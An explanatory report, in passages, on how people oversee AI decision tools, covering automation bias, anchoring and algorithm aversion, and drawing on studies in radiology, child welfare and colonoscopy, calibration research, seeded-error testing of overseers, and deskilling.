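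Another mechanism is anchoring, in which people who see an answer tend to start from it and adjust too little. This can happen the first time someone uses a system. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. One group saw the software's predictions along with the X-ray. The other group recorded provisional diagnoses, then saw the predictions and could change their minds.

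Radiologists who saw the software's predictions from the start agreed with them more often than those who answered first, whether the predictions were right or wrong. Those who answered first rarely changed an answer that the software contradicted, apparently because they had anchored on it. The anchoring effect was minimal for findings that could threaten the animal's life, possibly because the radiologists examined those more carefully whatever the software predicted. Anchoring can cause under-reliance as well as automation bias, depending on which answer comes first. It may help explain why clinicians in most of the datasets analysed by Campagner and colleagues erred more often by rejecting right advice than by accepting wrong advice, since all of them had answered before seeing any advice.

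The effort of checking also contributes to both errors. Checking takes time and concentration, which people weigh against what they expect to gain. Raees and Papangelis cite research suggesting that people accept less wrong advice when a mistake would have consequences for them, such as sending an unprofessional email to their boss, than when they are judging the mood of a tweet. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more as the AI output becomes harder to verify. The consequences for the overseer probably matter more here than those for the organisation. A caseworker who falls behind when she checks carefully, and gets no credit for the errors she catches, has good reason to accept the AI's advice without careful checking.

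Professionals who already have an answer may find it easiest to ignore AI advice. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) had people make a series of personal finance decisions with AI advice. The advice was always sound, and participants never learned whether they or the AI had been right. Participants who considered themselves experts still accepted less of it as the experiment went on. They had seen no errors that could have reduced their trust, so the researchers attribute the decline to the burden of repeatedly comparing the advice with their own view. They also cite a field study of three radiology departments. In two of them, radiologists found this comparison so demanding that they stopped using the AI results.

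Even an overseer who examines every case can miss an AI system's errors when they are rare, because most of the warning signs she sees will be false alarms. Suppose a warning sign, such as an unexpected figure in a summary, accompanies 90 percent of the system's wrong answers and 5 percent of its right ones. If the system is wrong in 20 percent of cases, an answer with the sign is wrong 82 percent of the time. If the system is wrong in only 0.5 percent of cases, an answer with the sign is wrong 8 percent of the time. The overseer of the more accurate system will learn to explain the unexpected figure away, because it is harmless about 11 times in 12.

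This differs from checking less after a run of success, because the reviewer still looks and still notices the sign of a possible error. Telling her to be more vigilant would therefore do little good. A quick way to follow up a suspicion would help, because an 8 percent chance of an error would then be worth a minute of her time. She also gets little practice at catching dangerous errors. If the system makes one in every 10,000 cases and she reviews 50 cases a day, she will see one about every 200 working days.

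All of these mechanisms can operate even if a person never sees the system fail. Someone who does see it fail may stop using it, a reaction researchers call algorithm aversion. Dietvorst and colleagues studied this reaction in tasks such as predicting how well students would do on an MBA course. De-Arteaga and colleagues, summarising this work, write that people may prefer human judgment even when the evidence clearly shows that the algorithm is more accurate. Letting people make slight adjustments to the algorithm's output reduces the aversion.

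Some loss of trust after a mistake is justified, but people can easily lose too much. If a system has been right in 180 of 200 cases and then makes another mistake, its record falls from 90 percent to 89.6 percent. A person who is right 80 percent of the time should still follow the system's advice, unless the mistake reveals a fault that is likely to recur. In that case, she should distrust the advice in cases the fault affects and keep following it in the others.

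Logg and colleagues found the contrary tendency, which they call algorithm appreciation: people give more weight to advice from an algorithm than to the same advice from a person. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because someone may start with a high opinion of algorithms and lose it after seeing one make an error. Wolczynski and colleagues cite Logg's work as showing that professional forecasters had much less algorithm appreciation than laypeople, and that their forecasts were less accurate as a result.

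Whether people accept wrong advice or reject right advice may also depend on the kind of task. De-Arteaga and colleagues observe that most research on automation bias concerns diagnosis, where there is a fact to discover, while most research on algorithm aversion concerns forecasts of what people will do. Even the best possible forecasts of human behaviour will often be wrong, so users of a forecasting tool see many errors.

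### Radiologists who stopped objecting

Goldsmith-Pinkham's study of software that detects blood clots in the lungs covers five years of ordinary hospital work, far longer than any experiment. Radiologists at first rejected 30 percent of the clots the software reported. This fell to 12 percent by the second year and then roughly levelled off. When the software reported no clot, they disagreed in 2 to 3 percent of scans throughout the study.

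The radiologists may have learned from what happened to patients that many of the reports they used to reject were right. They may also have begun to defer to the software without looking as closely. Goldsmith-Pinkham considers both explanations and adds that hospitals may encourage radiologists to agree with the software to avoid missed diagnoses and liability. The mix of hospitals and radiologists also changed during the study, and the vendor improved the software's interface.

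The rejection rate alone doesn't show which of these explanations is right, because its meaning depends on how many of the reports were false. If 10 in every 100 were false, radiologists who rejected 30 must have dismissed at least 20 real clots, and rejecting fewer was probably an improvement. If 30 in every 100 were false, radiologists who rejected only 12 must have accepted at least 18 false alarms.

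Radiologists who reject the software's findings at similar rates can be using it very differently. The system recorded how often each radiologist moved the cursor over the image that had triggered an alert. Radiologists who did this for about 26 percent of alerts agreed with 91 percent of the software's positive findings. Those who did it for about 8 percent of alerts and those who did it for about 45 percent both agreed with about 81 percent of the findings. Goldsmith-Pinkham suggests that some radiologists rejected findings because they bypassed the alerts, and others because they examined them closely.

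Follow-up scans provide a little evidence about whether the rejections were right. The published percentages and test statistics imply that only 26 patients had another scan within 30 days after a radiologist rejected a clot the software had reported. On the second scan, the radiologist and the software both found no clot in 17 patients and both found one in eight. If these results are taken at face value, the radiologists were right about two-thirds of the time.

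These numbers are too weak to settle the question. Only about one in 20 patients with a rejected report had a second scan, their physicians chose who got one, and a clot could have formed or dissolved between scans. Most importantly, the results combine all the years, and distinguishing learning from deference requires comparing the early rejections with the later ones.

A hospital could test whether its radiologists have learned when to trust the software or have come to defer to it. Radiologists who can't see the software's output would reread a random sample of its positive findings from each year to judge which were true. If the original readers had learned, they would have rejected fewer of the true findings over time but continued to reject the false ones. If they also rejected fewer of the false ones, that would suggest they had come to defer, at least in part.

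### A faulty score at a child-welfare hotline

A technical fault once gave real child-protection staff wrong risk scores, which researchers could hardly have done on purpose. In August 2016 Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave its child-welfare hotline staff a tool that summarises public records about a family in a score from 1 to 20. The staff decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. If a child scored 18 or more for the risk of placement outside the home, the tool marked an investigation as mandatory, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to decline it.

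Some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the tool displayed scores that were too high or too low. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores and compared them with what the staff had done. Staff investigated 66 percent of all reports the tool marked as mandatory, compared with 57 percent of those it marked by mistake. They were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those that should have scored higher and about 30 percent of the others.

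The staff had taken the tool into account. They investigated about 45 percent of reports both before and after it arrived, but the share rose from 58 to 71 percent for reports with a recalculated score in the mandatory range. The investigations also support their decisions to override low scores. Among investigated reports with displayed scores between 11 and 15, social workers opened a case for more than half of those with scores that were too low and for 15 percent of the others.

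"Wrong" here means different from the recalculated score, which could itself be a poor prediction of what would happen to the child. The 57 percent figure therefore doesn't prove automation bias. Most displayed scores were equal or close to the recalculated ones, so many of the reports marked by mistake probably scored just below the threshold and may well have deserved an investigation.

The staff also didn't need to suspect a fault in the tool to get these results. They had heard the caller and could look up the family's records themselves, including the values the tool had misread. Anyone who gave these records some weight would tend to disagree with a score that left them out. The caseworker in the invented benefits office sees only the records the software fetched, so they would not have had this protection.

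De-Arteaga and colleagues think it was important that the staff had this access to the original records and had learned to make decisions before the tool existed. Whether people who have only ever worked with a score could do as well depends partly on their training. The study used past decisions, so the researchers could not vary these conditions one at a time to see which mattered most. Still, it is some of the best evidence that professionals can catch an AI system's errors in real work when they have their own information about the case.

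### What reduces wrong acceptance, and what reduces all acceptance?

The most popular remedy is to have the system explain its answer so that people can spot mistakes. But a system can explain a wrong answer as fluently as a right one. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes experiments by Steyvers and colleagues with 301 people, in which longer explanations from language models made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The explanations seem to have made all of the advice more convincing. Raees and Papangelis list two common kinds of explanation as having no effect on appropriate reliance: those based on similar examples and those based on the features that influenced the answer.

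According to *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, people can make better use of AI when an explanation shows where the AI's reasoning differs from their own. Explanations probably also help more when they are easy to check. A radiologist needs only a few seconds to look at a spot the software has circled, but she can verify little in a list of 40 factors with numerical weights.

Displaying the system's confidence should affect reliance more selectively, because people could follow confident answers and question doubtful ones. This works only if the system is less confident when it is wrong, and the model that Xu and colleagues tested hardly was. Even when a system does meet this condition, people may not use the information. Raees and Papangelis list showing the AI's uncertainty as having no effect. In the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, however, GPT-4o's probability estimates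 did help people who had to judge every statement. The evidence doesn't show that displaying confidence reliably reduces acceptance of wrong advice or of advice in general.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested cognitive forcing functions, which are designs that force people to think about a case. The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI system suggested an answer and explained it, but was wrong on a quarter of the questions. Two simple designs showed the suggestion immediately, one of which also showed the system's confidence when it was uncertain. The three forcing designs made participants either answer before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to see it.

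Participants accepted 64 percent of the wrong suggestions with the simple designs and 48 percent with the forcing designs. The table shows how often they identified the right ingredient. Its last row is an estimate based on the other two rows.

| | No AI | Simple designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
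| Questions where the AI was right (estimate) | 40% | 72% | 67% |

Forcing people to think made them much more accurate when the AI system was wrong, though still far less accurate than people who never saw its suggestion. It also seems to have lowered their accuracy by about five points when the system was right. Because right suggestions were three times as common as wrong ones, the gain and the loss nearly cancelled out, and overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the simple and the forcing designs.

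The five-point loss could be due to chance, but if it is real, it matters more as systems improve. If a system were wrong on 5 percent of questions and people behaved the same way, forcing them to think would lower their overall accuracy by nearly four points. Doing so could still be worthwhile if the errors it prevents are much worse than the ones it causes.

No forcing design did significantly better than the other two, so there is no evidence here that the 30-second pause was especially useful. Displaying the system's confidence made no significant difference compared with the explanation alone. Participants found the forcing designs more complex than the simple ones, and those who liked and trusted a design more tended to do worse when the AI system was wrong. The benefits were larger on average for people who enjoy thinking hard, who may not be the people an organisation most needs to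 help.

One of these designs has people decide before seeing the advice, and the study of veterinary radiologists tested it with professionals. Radiologists who answered first agreed with the software less often, both when it was right and when it was wrong. The software was more accurate than they were, so agreeing with it more could have helped them a great deal. But the group that saw its predictions immediately did only marginally better, because they also accepted more of its mistakes. Answering first took no more time overall, but it made radiologists less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the software, which is when a second opinion would probably be most useful. Fogliato and colleagues cite two earlier experiments in which laypeople decided first. One found a marginal gain in accuracy and the other found no difference.

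A hospital might still have good reasons to ask radiologists for their own answer before they see the software's. This preserves an independent opinion, which lets the hospital measure how radiologists use the software and notice when their own readings get worse. But the hospital should not expect the procedure to make radiologists reject only the bad advice.

A more specific prompt may help people reject bad AI output without also rejecting more good output. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI system's plan for a writing task along with the draft it produced. Some had to identify the plan's assumptions, some had to consider what would happen if a step changed, and some had to do both. Looking for assumptions reduced over-reliance (accepting bad output) the most and didn't make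 the task more mentally demanding. The groups did not differ significantly in under-reliance (rejecting good output).

Doing both exercises was no better and may have been worse. Participants thought the "what if" questions were more helpful, so an organisation that asks staff which prompt they prefer could choose the less effective one. The experiment used writing tasks, so the result may not apply to diagnosis or to approving the plans of AI systems that act by themselves.

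Adding prompts can also make people think less about each one. *Who Does What?* (2026), a paper on the roles people give to language models, notes that some studies found forcing functions made automation bias worse, and mentions alert fatigue among physicians. A doctor who has to confirm 60 warnings in a shift will soon confirm them without reading.

Giving advice less often is one way to reduce that burden. Wolczynski and colleagues compared an AI adviser that always gave advice with one that told users it would withhold advice on some decisions. The researchers chose those decisions at random, so the remaining advice was no better. Participants who considered themselves experts nevertheless accepted more of the advice they got, and their acceptance declined less over time. There was also some exploratory evidence that they accepted more of the advice that would have improved their decisions.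 Participants with a low opinion of their expertise tended to accept less, so a bank that introduced such a system to get experienced advisers to accept more advice could make beginners less willing to take good advice.

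## What must a person know and be able to do to oversee an AI system?

An overseer needs skill in the task itself, knowledge of where the particular system tends to err, and the ability to stop the system or alert someone who can. She also needs an accurate view of her own ability, because people who consider themselves experts may use AI advice differently from people who don't, and they may be wrong about their expertise.

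What an overseer must know and be able to do depends on the job. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes three increasingly demanding forms of effective oversight. In the least demanding, a person takes over when the AI system fails or reaches its limits. The next requires her to find errors in its output. In the most demanding, she corrects wrong output and leaves right output alone so reliably that she and the system do better together than either does alone. A driver who only has to take the wheel when a warning sounds must react quickly and drive well, but he doesn't need to know why the software failed. A radiologist looking for tumours that the software missed gets no warning, so she must be able to find them herself.

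### What goes wrong when a part is missing

Without skill in the task, an overseer has nothing to compare the AI output with. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong AI output more often than others do. But experience only partly protects against this error. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that in the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, moderately experienced radiologists rated only 24.8 percent of scans correctly when the AI suggestion was wrong, five percentage points more than the inexperienced group.

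An overseer can be excellent at the task and still check the wrong cases. Suppose that software in the invented benefits office assesses 600 claims and gets 60 wrong. Ten of the errors are among 500 claims from people with regular jobs, and 50 are among 100 claims from self-employed people. A caseworker has time to check 100 claims and recognises every error she looks at. If she knows only that the software is right 90 percent of the time, she has to pick claims at random and will find about 10 errors. If she knows that it is less accurate on claims from self-employed people, she can check those 100 claims and find 50 errors.

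*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) measures the value of knowing a system's weaknesses by the losses a user avoids when she stops relying on AI where it does more harm than good. In the model, this value shrinks as the system becomes more reliable. People can also misjudge a system's overall accuracy. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models a worker using a system that is right 65 percent of the time. If she believes it is right 70 percent of the time, she may rely on it too much. If she believes it is right only 60 percent of the time, she does more of the work by hand and can miss out on the system's benefits. Both papers are theoretical, so they explain why an overseer should know a system's weaknesses but don't show how much that knowledge is worth in a real workplace.

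An overseer who notices an error also has to decide what to do about it. If the error is isolated, correcting the case in front of her is enough. But if the software has started matching bank accounts to the wrong claimants, correcting her own cases leaves the same fault in everyone else's. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, in which someone changes or blocks single outputs, from systemic oversight, in which someone follows results over many cases and retrains or redesigns the system. Different people often do these jobs, so a caseworker has to recognise a pattern of errors and know whom to tell. She also has to know how to continue the work with the software switched off. She is unlikely to do all this well under pressure without practice.

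### Who gains most from AI help?

The most direct evidence on self-knowledge comes from *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI* (Caplin, Deming and colleagues, 2024), in which 732 people online looked at 160 photographs and stated the probability that each person shown was over 21. The researchers randomly chose 493 participants to see an AI system's estimate for half the photographs. The system was more accurate than about 94 percent of people working alone, but participants knew only that it was better than the average person and worse than the best.

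The researchers measured two traits on photographs without AI help. Ability was the share of photographs a participant put on the right side of 50 percent. Calibration was how closely her confidence matched that share:

calibration = −|average confidence − share right|

A perfect score is zero. Someone who is 80 percent confident on average but right 65 percent of the time scores −15 percentage points. Nearly 80 percent of people working alone were overconfident.

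AI help raised average accuracy by 6.9 percentage points, from 65.5 percent. People with less ability gained more, and among people of equal ability, those who were better calibrated gained more. Confidence also affected which mistakes people made. More confident participants lost more on photographs where the AI system was right, presumably because they rejected its advice, while less confident participants lost more where it was wrong.

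*Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) reanalyzes the chest X-ray experiment by Agarwal and colleagues to look for the same pattern among professionals. Martin also co-wrote the photograph study. The June 2026 version covers 68 radiologists who read the same X-rays with and without AI predictions. Martin measured their ability and calibration on half the patients and their gain from AI on the other half.

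The table applies the published estimates from both studies to four hypothetical people. "High" and "low" mean one standard deviation above and below the average.

| Ability and calibration | Photographs: accuracy without AI | Photographs: accuracy with AI | Photographs: gain | Radiologists: gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High ability, high calibration | 70.1% | 75.5% | 5.4 points | 2.2 points |
| High ability, low calibration | 69.8% | 72.4% | 2.7 points | −1.5 points |
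| Low ability, high calibration | 62.2% | 71.9% | 9.7 points | 5.1 points |
| Low ability, low calibration | 61.8% | 68.8% | 7.0 points | 1.4 points |

In both studies, people who aren't very good at the task and know it gain the most from AI, and people who are good at it but misjudge themselves gain the least. The two groups in between rank differently in each study. But the people who gain the most aren't necessarily the best overseers. In the photograph study, the person with low ability and high calibration gains 9.7 points but still ends up less accurate than the person who scores high on both. An organisation choosing overseers should therefore compare how accurate people are with the AI system, not how much it improves them. Accuracy with AI was about 1.5 points higher for each standard deviation of calibration and about 1.8 points higher for each standard deviation of ability. Without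 AI, calibration made almost no difference to accuracy.

The studies also differ in the size and certainty of their results. AI predictions raised the 68 radiologists' accuracy by only 1.8 points on average, and the result for ability was not statistically significant. In a later version of the reanalysis, which includes all 227 radiologists, the results for ability and calibration are both statistically significant but only about a third as large as in the photograph study. Each additional standard deviation of ability lowered the gain by 0.69 points (95 percent confidence interval 0.20 to 1.17), and each additional standard deviation of calibration raised it by 0.49 points (0.06 to 0.93). The calibration result lost its significance in several checks, including one restricted to readings with the patient's clinical history. Martin did not register the analysis in advance, which leaves more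 room for chance findings.

Calibration alone did not predict which radiologists gained from AI. Among radiologists of similar accuracy, the better calibrated gained more. But better-calibrated radiologists also tended to be more accurate (the published estimates imply a correlation of roughly 0.7), and more accurate radiologists gained less. These two tendencies cancelled out, so a hospital that gave AI predictions to its best-calibrated radiologists would not have reached those who benefit most.

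The measure also averages many answers, so an overseer can score perfectly without knowing which of her answers to give up.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found a similar difference by experience in ordinary medical work. In a colonoscopy, an endoscopist uses a camera to look in the bowel for polyps, growths that can turn into cancer. Thirteen endoscopists in Norway worked first without detection software and then with it. Those who had done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies before the study found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 31.9 percent of examinations without the software and 39.5 percent with it. More experienced endoscopists showed no significant change. The study did not measure calibration, so it supports only the finding about ability.

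### The conditions that make proficiency useful

Even a proficient overseer can achieve little without time to check the system's decisions. In a Business Today opinion column, a partner at the consulting firm KPMG in India warns that a team used to reviewing 50 decisions a day may soon face 500. For one person working an eight-hour day, that would cut the time per decision from almost ten minutes to less than one. The numbers are illustrative, and KPMG has a commercial interest in advising companies on AI, but an organisation can easily check its own figures.

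Time is also of little use if the overseer sees only what the AI system shows her. The child-welfare staff in Allegheny County had heard the callers and could open the original records, which probably helped them resist some of the faulty scores. Overseers need to be able to get independent information like this quickly, because a caseworker who has to wait two days for a file will seldom request it on a suspicion.

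She also needs authority. Gaube and colleagues point out that to intervene, a person must understand that something is wrong and have enough control to change it. They warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to prevent it. Authority to correct single cases is not enough if only a distant IT department can switch the system off.

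Formal authority to stop a system won't help an overseer much if using it damages her career. Suppose that stopping the benefits software for a morning costs €2,000 and an undetected fault costs €50,000. Stopping it is then worthwhile when the chance of a fault exceeds 4 percent. At that threshold, 24 out of 25 stops will find nothing wrong. A manager who treats those 24 as mistakes teaches his staff to wait until they are nearly certain, by which time the fault may have done most of its damage. This reasoning rests on assumed costs rather than a study of workplaces, so how often it happens is an open question. Managers still have a reason to judge a stop by what the overseer knew when she made it.

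### What can a general AI course teach?

Many organisations rely on courses in AI literacy, a general understanding of how AI systems work and where they fail. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a preprint summarised in NEJM Clinician, reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan that tested how physicians who had taken such a course responded to bad advice. Forty-four physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI-literacy programme worked through six invented cases and could consult GPT-4o's suggestions. The trial randomly assigned each physician to either error-free suggestions or suggestions with deliberate, clinically significant errors. About 70 percent consulted the model, and those in the group with flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

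Physicians with 20 hours of training were still misled by a persuasive model's mistakes. The trial can't show whether the course helped, because every participant had taken it. An earlier trial in Pakistan, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, has the same limitation, since all 60 of its physicians had been trained on language models.

The difference in scores also reflects more than automation bias, because the comparison group received correct suggestions, which presumably helped them. A physician who rejected every wrong suggestion would have had to rely on unaided judgment and could still have scored lower than a colleague who received good advice. The researchers would have needed a third group, working without the model, to separate the harm of bad advice from the benefit of good advice.

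*Beyond the Steeper Curve* reports that people who used AI in a study by Fernandes and colleagues performed about 3 points better but overestimated their performance by about 4 points. In the same study, people with more AI literacy judged their own performance less accurately. This correlation doesn't show that learning about AI makes people worse judges of themselves, since enthusiasts may both read more about AI and expect more from it. But it suggests that an organisation should not treat a high score on an AI-literacy test as proof that someone can oversee a system.

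A general course can teach that language models produce fluent errors, that most alarms are false when the condition is rare, and what a developer means by "95 percent accuracy". These ideas are worth learning once because they apply to many systems. But a caseworker won't learn from the course that her office's software handles claims from self-employed people poorly, because that depends on the product, the version and the local claims. She also won't learn how good she is at the task unless she works through real cases and someone marks her answers. Finally, she needs authority and time, which no course can give her.

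Training people to judge their own accuracy looks more promising. In *Are You Really Sure?* (2024), some participants received help calibrating their confidence before they worked with an AI system that was right 75 percent of the time. When they disagreed with the system, they were more likely than other participants to choose the answer held with more confidence. Their final answers were more accurate than the system's alone, while those of participants without this help were not. Better use of advice may explain only part of the gain, because the calibrated participants were already right 78 percent of the time before they saw the system's advice.

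Caplin and colleagues did not test training, but they cite earlier research in which training improved calibration, sometimes in less than an hour. One study they cite, by Haddara and Rahnev, found that feedback reduced people's bias but did not change their sensitivity. Feedback may therefore teach an overconfident person to be less sure of everything without teaching her which answers to doubt.

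### Testing overseers with seeded errors

An organisation can plant errors to test whether its overseers catch them. Airports do this with threat image projection, in which software adds a picture of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray image of a real bag. The screener has to treat the threat as real until she learns that it was a test, and the software records whether she caught it. A benefits office could add old claims with known answers to a caseworker's queue and attach a wrong AI recommendation to some of them.

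The test should measure each overseer's hit rate, which is the share of wrong outputs she rejects, and her false-alarm rate, which is the share of right outputs she rejects. The hit rate alone can't show whether she judges well, because someone who rejects everything scores 100 percent. Suppose an AI system is wrong in 20 of 1,000 real cases. An overseer with a hit rate of 80 percent and a false-alarm rate of 5 percent will catch 16 errors and reject 49 right answers. That could be an excellent result if a missed error means a death and a false alarm means an extra phone call, but it would be a poor one if both did equal harm.

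A useful estimate requires many seeded cases. The table is based on an overseer who catches 80 percent of the errors and an organisation that plants one error a day, five days a week.

| Seeded errors | Caught | 95 percent interval for her true hit rate | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 | 58% to 92% | 4 weeks |
| 60 | 48 | 68% to 88% | 12 weeks |
| 240 | 192 | 74% to 85% | 48 weeks |

After testing an overseer on 20 seeded errors, the organisation can't tell whether she catches about 60 percent of errors or 92 percent. Sixty seeded errors give a usable estimate, to within about 10 percentage points. The organisation would need to test two overseers on about 80 seeded errors each to have an 80 percent chance of distinguishing one who catches 80 percent from one who catches 60 percent. Rankings of staff after a month of testing would therefore mostly reflect luck. The organisation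 can estimate the team's overall performance sooner, because testing 12 overseers on 20 seeded errors each gives 240 results.

Estimating the false-alarm rate takes more cases, because the rate is low and small differences in it matter when most output is right. Estimating a rate of about 5 percent to within 3 percentage points takes around 200 cases in which the system was right. Some of these can be ordinary cases whose right answer the office later confirms, rather than seeded ones, provided it checks accepted and rejected cases equally carefully.

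Seeding also gives overseers practice with rare errors. Someone who would otherwise meet one dangerous mistake in 200 working days can practise on one every week, with immediate feedback. But people who expect planted errors probably look harder than they otherwise would, so the measured hit rate applies only while the seeding continues.

The test also covers only mistakes that someone thought to plant. Airport screeners know what a gun looks like, but a new version of an AI system may fail in ways that nobody has seen. The office should draw its seeded errors from the system's past errors and add new kinds as they are found. Sixty seeded errors spread over six kinds leave only ten of each, so the office should concentrate on the few kinds that would do the most harm.

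A seeded case must never affect a real person. The payment system has to block any decision on a seeded claim, and no one should attach false AI output to the case of a patient about to be treated. For live work such as colonoscopy, overseers can be tested on recorded videos in a separate session, although they will then know it is a test. The organisation should also rehearse how it responds once a fault is detected. For example, several caseworkers could receive the same fault on the same morning while a manager times how long it takes for someone to report a pattern and stop the software.

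### A curriculum for endoscopists

The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy has one of the more detailed professional curricula for working with AI, which Mori, Kopylov and colleagues published in December 2025 as *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy*. A task force of 25 members, with three advisers from computer engineering, searched the literature and drafted six statements. The members, the advisers and a larger group of voters then rated the statements anonymously. All six reached the required 80 percent agreement in the first round.

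| Phase | What the curriculum asks for | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Before adoption | Basic competence in standard endoscopy | 93% |
| Before adoption | A basic understanding of AI concepts | 90% |
| Before adoption | Educational programmes that include practice with approved systems | 99% |
| Training | Awareness of biases such as automation bias and algorithm aversion | 93% |
| Training | Training not to rely exclusively on AI for clinical decisions | 97% |
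| Independent use | Monitoring of quality before, during and after introduction | 92% |

The curriculum puts ordinary skill first because an endoscopist has to steer the camera to the right place and interpret what she sees, and software can't mark a polyp that never appears on the screen. The suggested AI lessons cover how machine learning works, how data quality affects a system, what performance figures mean, and where systems fail. Mori and colleagues admit that nobody has defined the minimum an endoscopist must know. They suspect that practice with a specific tool matters more than theory, and they make no recommendation on whether trainees should use AI from the start or only after learning the basics.

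For the last phase, the main example of a quality measure is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma, a type of polyp that can become cancerous. A clinic that measures this rate before installing detection software can see whether the software helps there. This is sensible because randomised trials found that the software helps, but a meta-analysis of non-randomised studies from everyday practice found no improvement. Mori and colleagues suggest that a clinic consider withdrawing the software if it has unwanted effects. They also suggest a period without it to see how endoscopists perform unaided, which could help show whether working with AI weakens their skills.

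The task force based the curriculum on expert opinion because it found no prospective studies it could use to grade the evidence. Several members, including Mori, have received fees from companies that make endoscopy equipment. Mori and colleagues write that no study, in endoscopy or any other field, had examined training to improve how people interact with AI. That claim seems slightly too strong given the calibration experiment in *Are You Really Sure?*, but no one appears to have tested this curriculum.

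The curriculum's largest gap is that it sets no test of whether an endoscopist can recognise wrong AI output. A clinic's adenoma detection rate doesn't measure this, because good software can raise the rate even if the endoscopists accept every false alarm and never notice what the software misses. None of the curriculum's six statements covers whom to alert or who may switch the system off. Awareness of automation bias is also a weak remedy if people who know about it still accept wrong advice, as the physicians in Pakistan may have done.

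Many of the curriculum's other remedies are outside the endoscopist's control. To reduce automation bias, it recommends fewer on-screen alarms, fewer false positives, less mental load and simpler interfaces, which only the manufacturer or the hospital can provide. A complete specification must therefore cover the people who buy the system and organise the work as well as those who use it.

| Role | Needs to know | Needs to be able to do | How to check |
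|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer | The task itself, the situations in which this system fails most, and her own hit and false-alarm rates | Judge a case without the AI output, override it, recognise a repeated fault, stop the system and continue without it | Unaided cases with known answers, seeded errors, and a rehearsed stop |
| Manager | How long a proper check takes, how the team performs, and what an unnecessary stop costs compared with a missed fault | Limit caseloads, act on reports, protect people who object in good faith, and withdraw the system | Time spent per case, the response to each report, and quality before, during and after introduction |
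| Buyer | Which cases the developer tested, how local cases differ, and how often the system makes each kind of error | Arrange a local trial, secure access to original records and a working off switch, and refuse a system that lacks them | Results of the local trial, and a contract that requires notice of updates |

One physician may fill all three roles in a small clinic, but in a large organisation the buyer may never meet the overseers. The buyer's choice of system still determines whether overseers can see the original records and how many false alarms they will face each day, so overseers should try the system before the organisation signs the contract.

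The specification also has to cover updates, since each one can make what the overseer knows about the system out of date. The buyer should require the developer to describe what changed and provide new error rates. The manager then has to reduce caseloads temporarily and retest the overseers with new seeded errors.

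## Does working with AI weaken the skills that oversight needs?

An overseer who passes her tests when the software arrives may fail them two years later, because the software now does the work that kept her in practice. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in industrial plants and aircraft cockpits in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Engineers automate the tasks they can specify and leave the rest to operators, who must also watch the system and take over when it fails. Taking over usually requires more skill than routine operation because something has gone wrong, but the operator has had less practice. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which seldom need anyone to step in, may require the greatest investment in training.

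Operators may see the problem too. Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present at night, or the operators would switch the process to manual.

### Losing a skill, never having it, and not being ready

People use "deskilling" for several problems that need different remedies. In one, an operator who once controlled a process smoothly loses the skill. She corrects too much, so the output swings around its target, and she can't tell whether a fault or her own handling is causing the swings. Practice should bring the skill back.

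People who start work after a task is automated may never learn to do it themselves. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on supervisors who had once run them by hand, and that later generations could not be expected to have the same skills. She thought classroom teaching was a poor substitute for that experience because people understand and remember little of what they never use.

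A skilled operator can also be unprepared to take over. In plants without automation, operators sometimes came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over within seconds can't do this, and neither can a driver who must suddenly take the wheel from a self-steering car. More practice won't solve this if the job is designed without time to assess the situation.

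### Two studies of colonoscopy

The best-known medical evidence comes from four Polish centres that introduced polyp-detection software in late 2021. The centres were taking part in a randomised trial, so they used the software on some days and not on others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The adenoma detection rate in these colonoscopies fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent.

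In the Norwegian study by Pedersen and colleagues, the endoscopists worked with the software for a period, then went back to working without it. Detection in this last phase did not differ significantly from detection in the first phase.

| | Poland | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Endoscopists | 19, each with more than 2,000 colonoscopies | 6 with more than 1,000 colonoscopies, 7 with 100 to 1,000 |
| Colonoscopies | 1,443, all unaided | 5,013 in three phases |
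| Timing of the later unaided work | Days without AI, while AI ran on other days | After the removal of AI |
| What counted as a detection | At least one adenoma or cancer | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more, with size judged by eye |
| Unaided detection before and after | 28.4% and 22.4% | More experienced: 28.3% and 27.2%. Less experienced: 31.9% and 36.3% |
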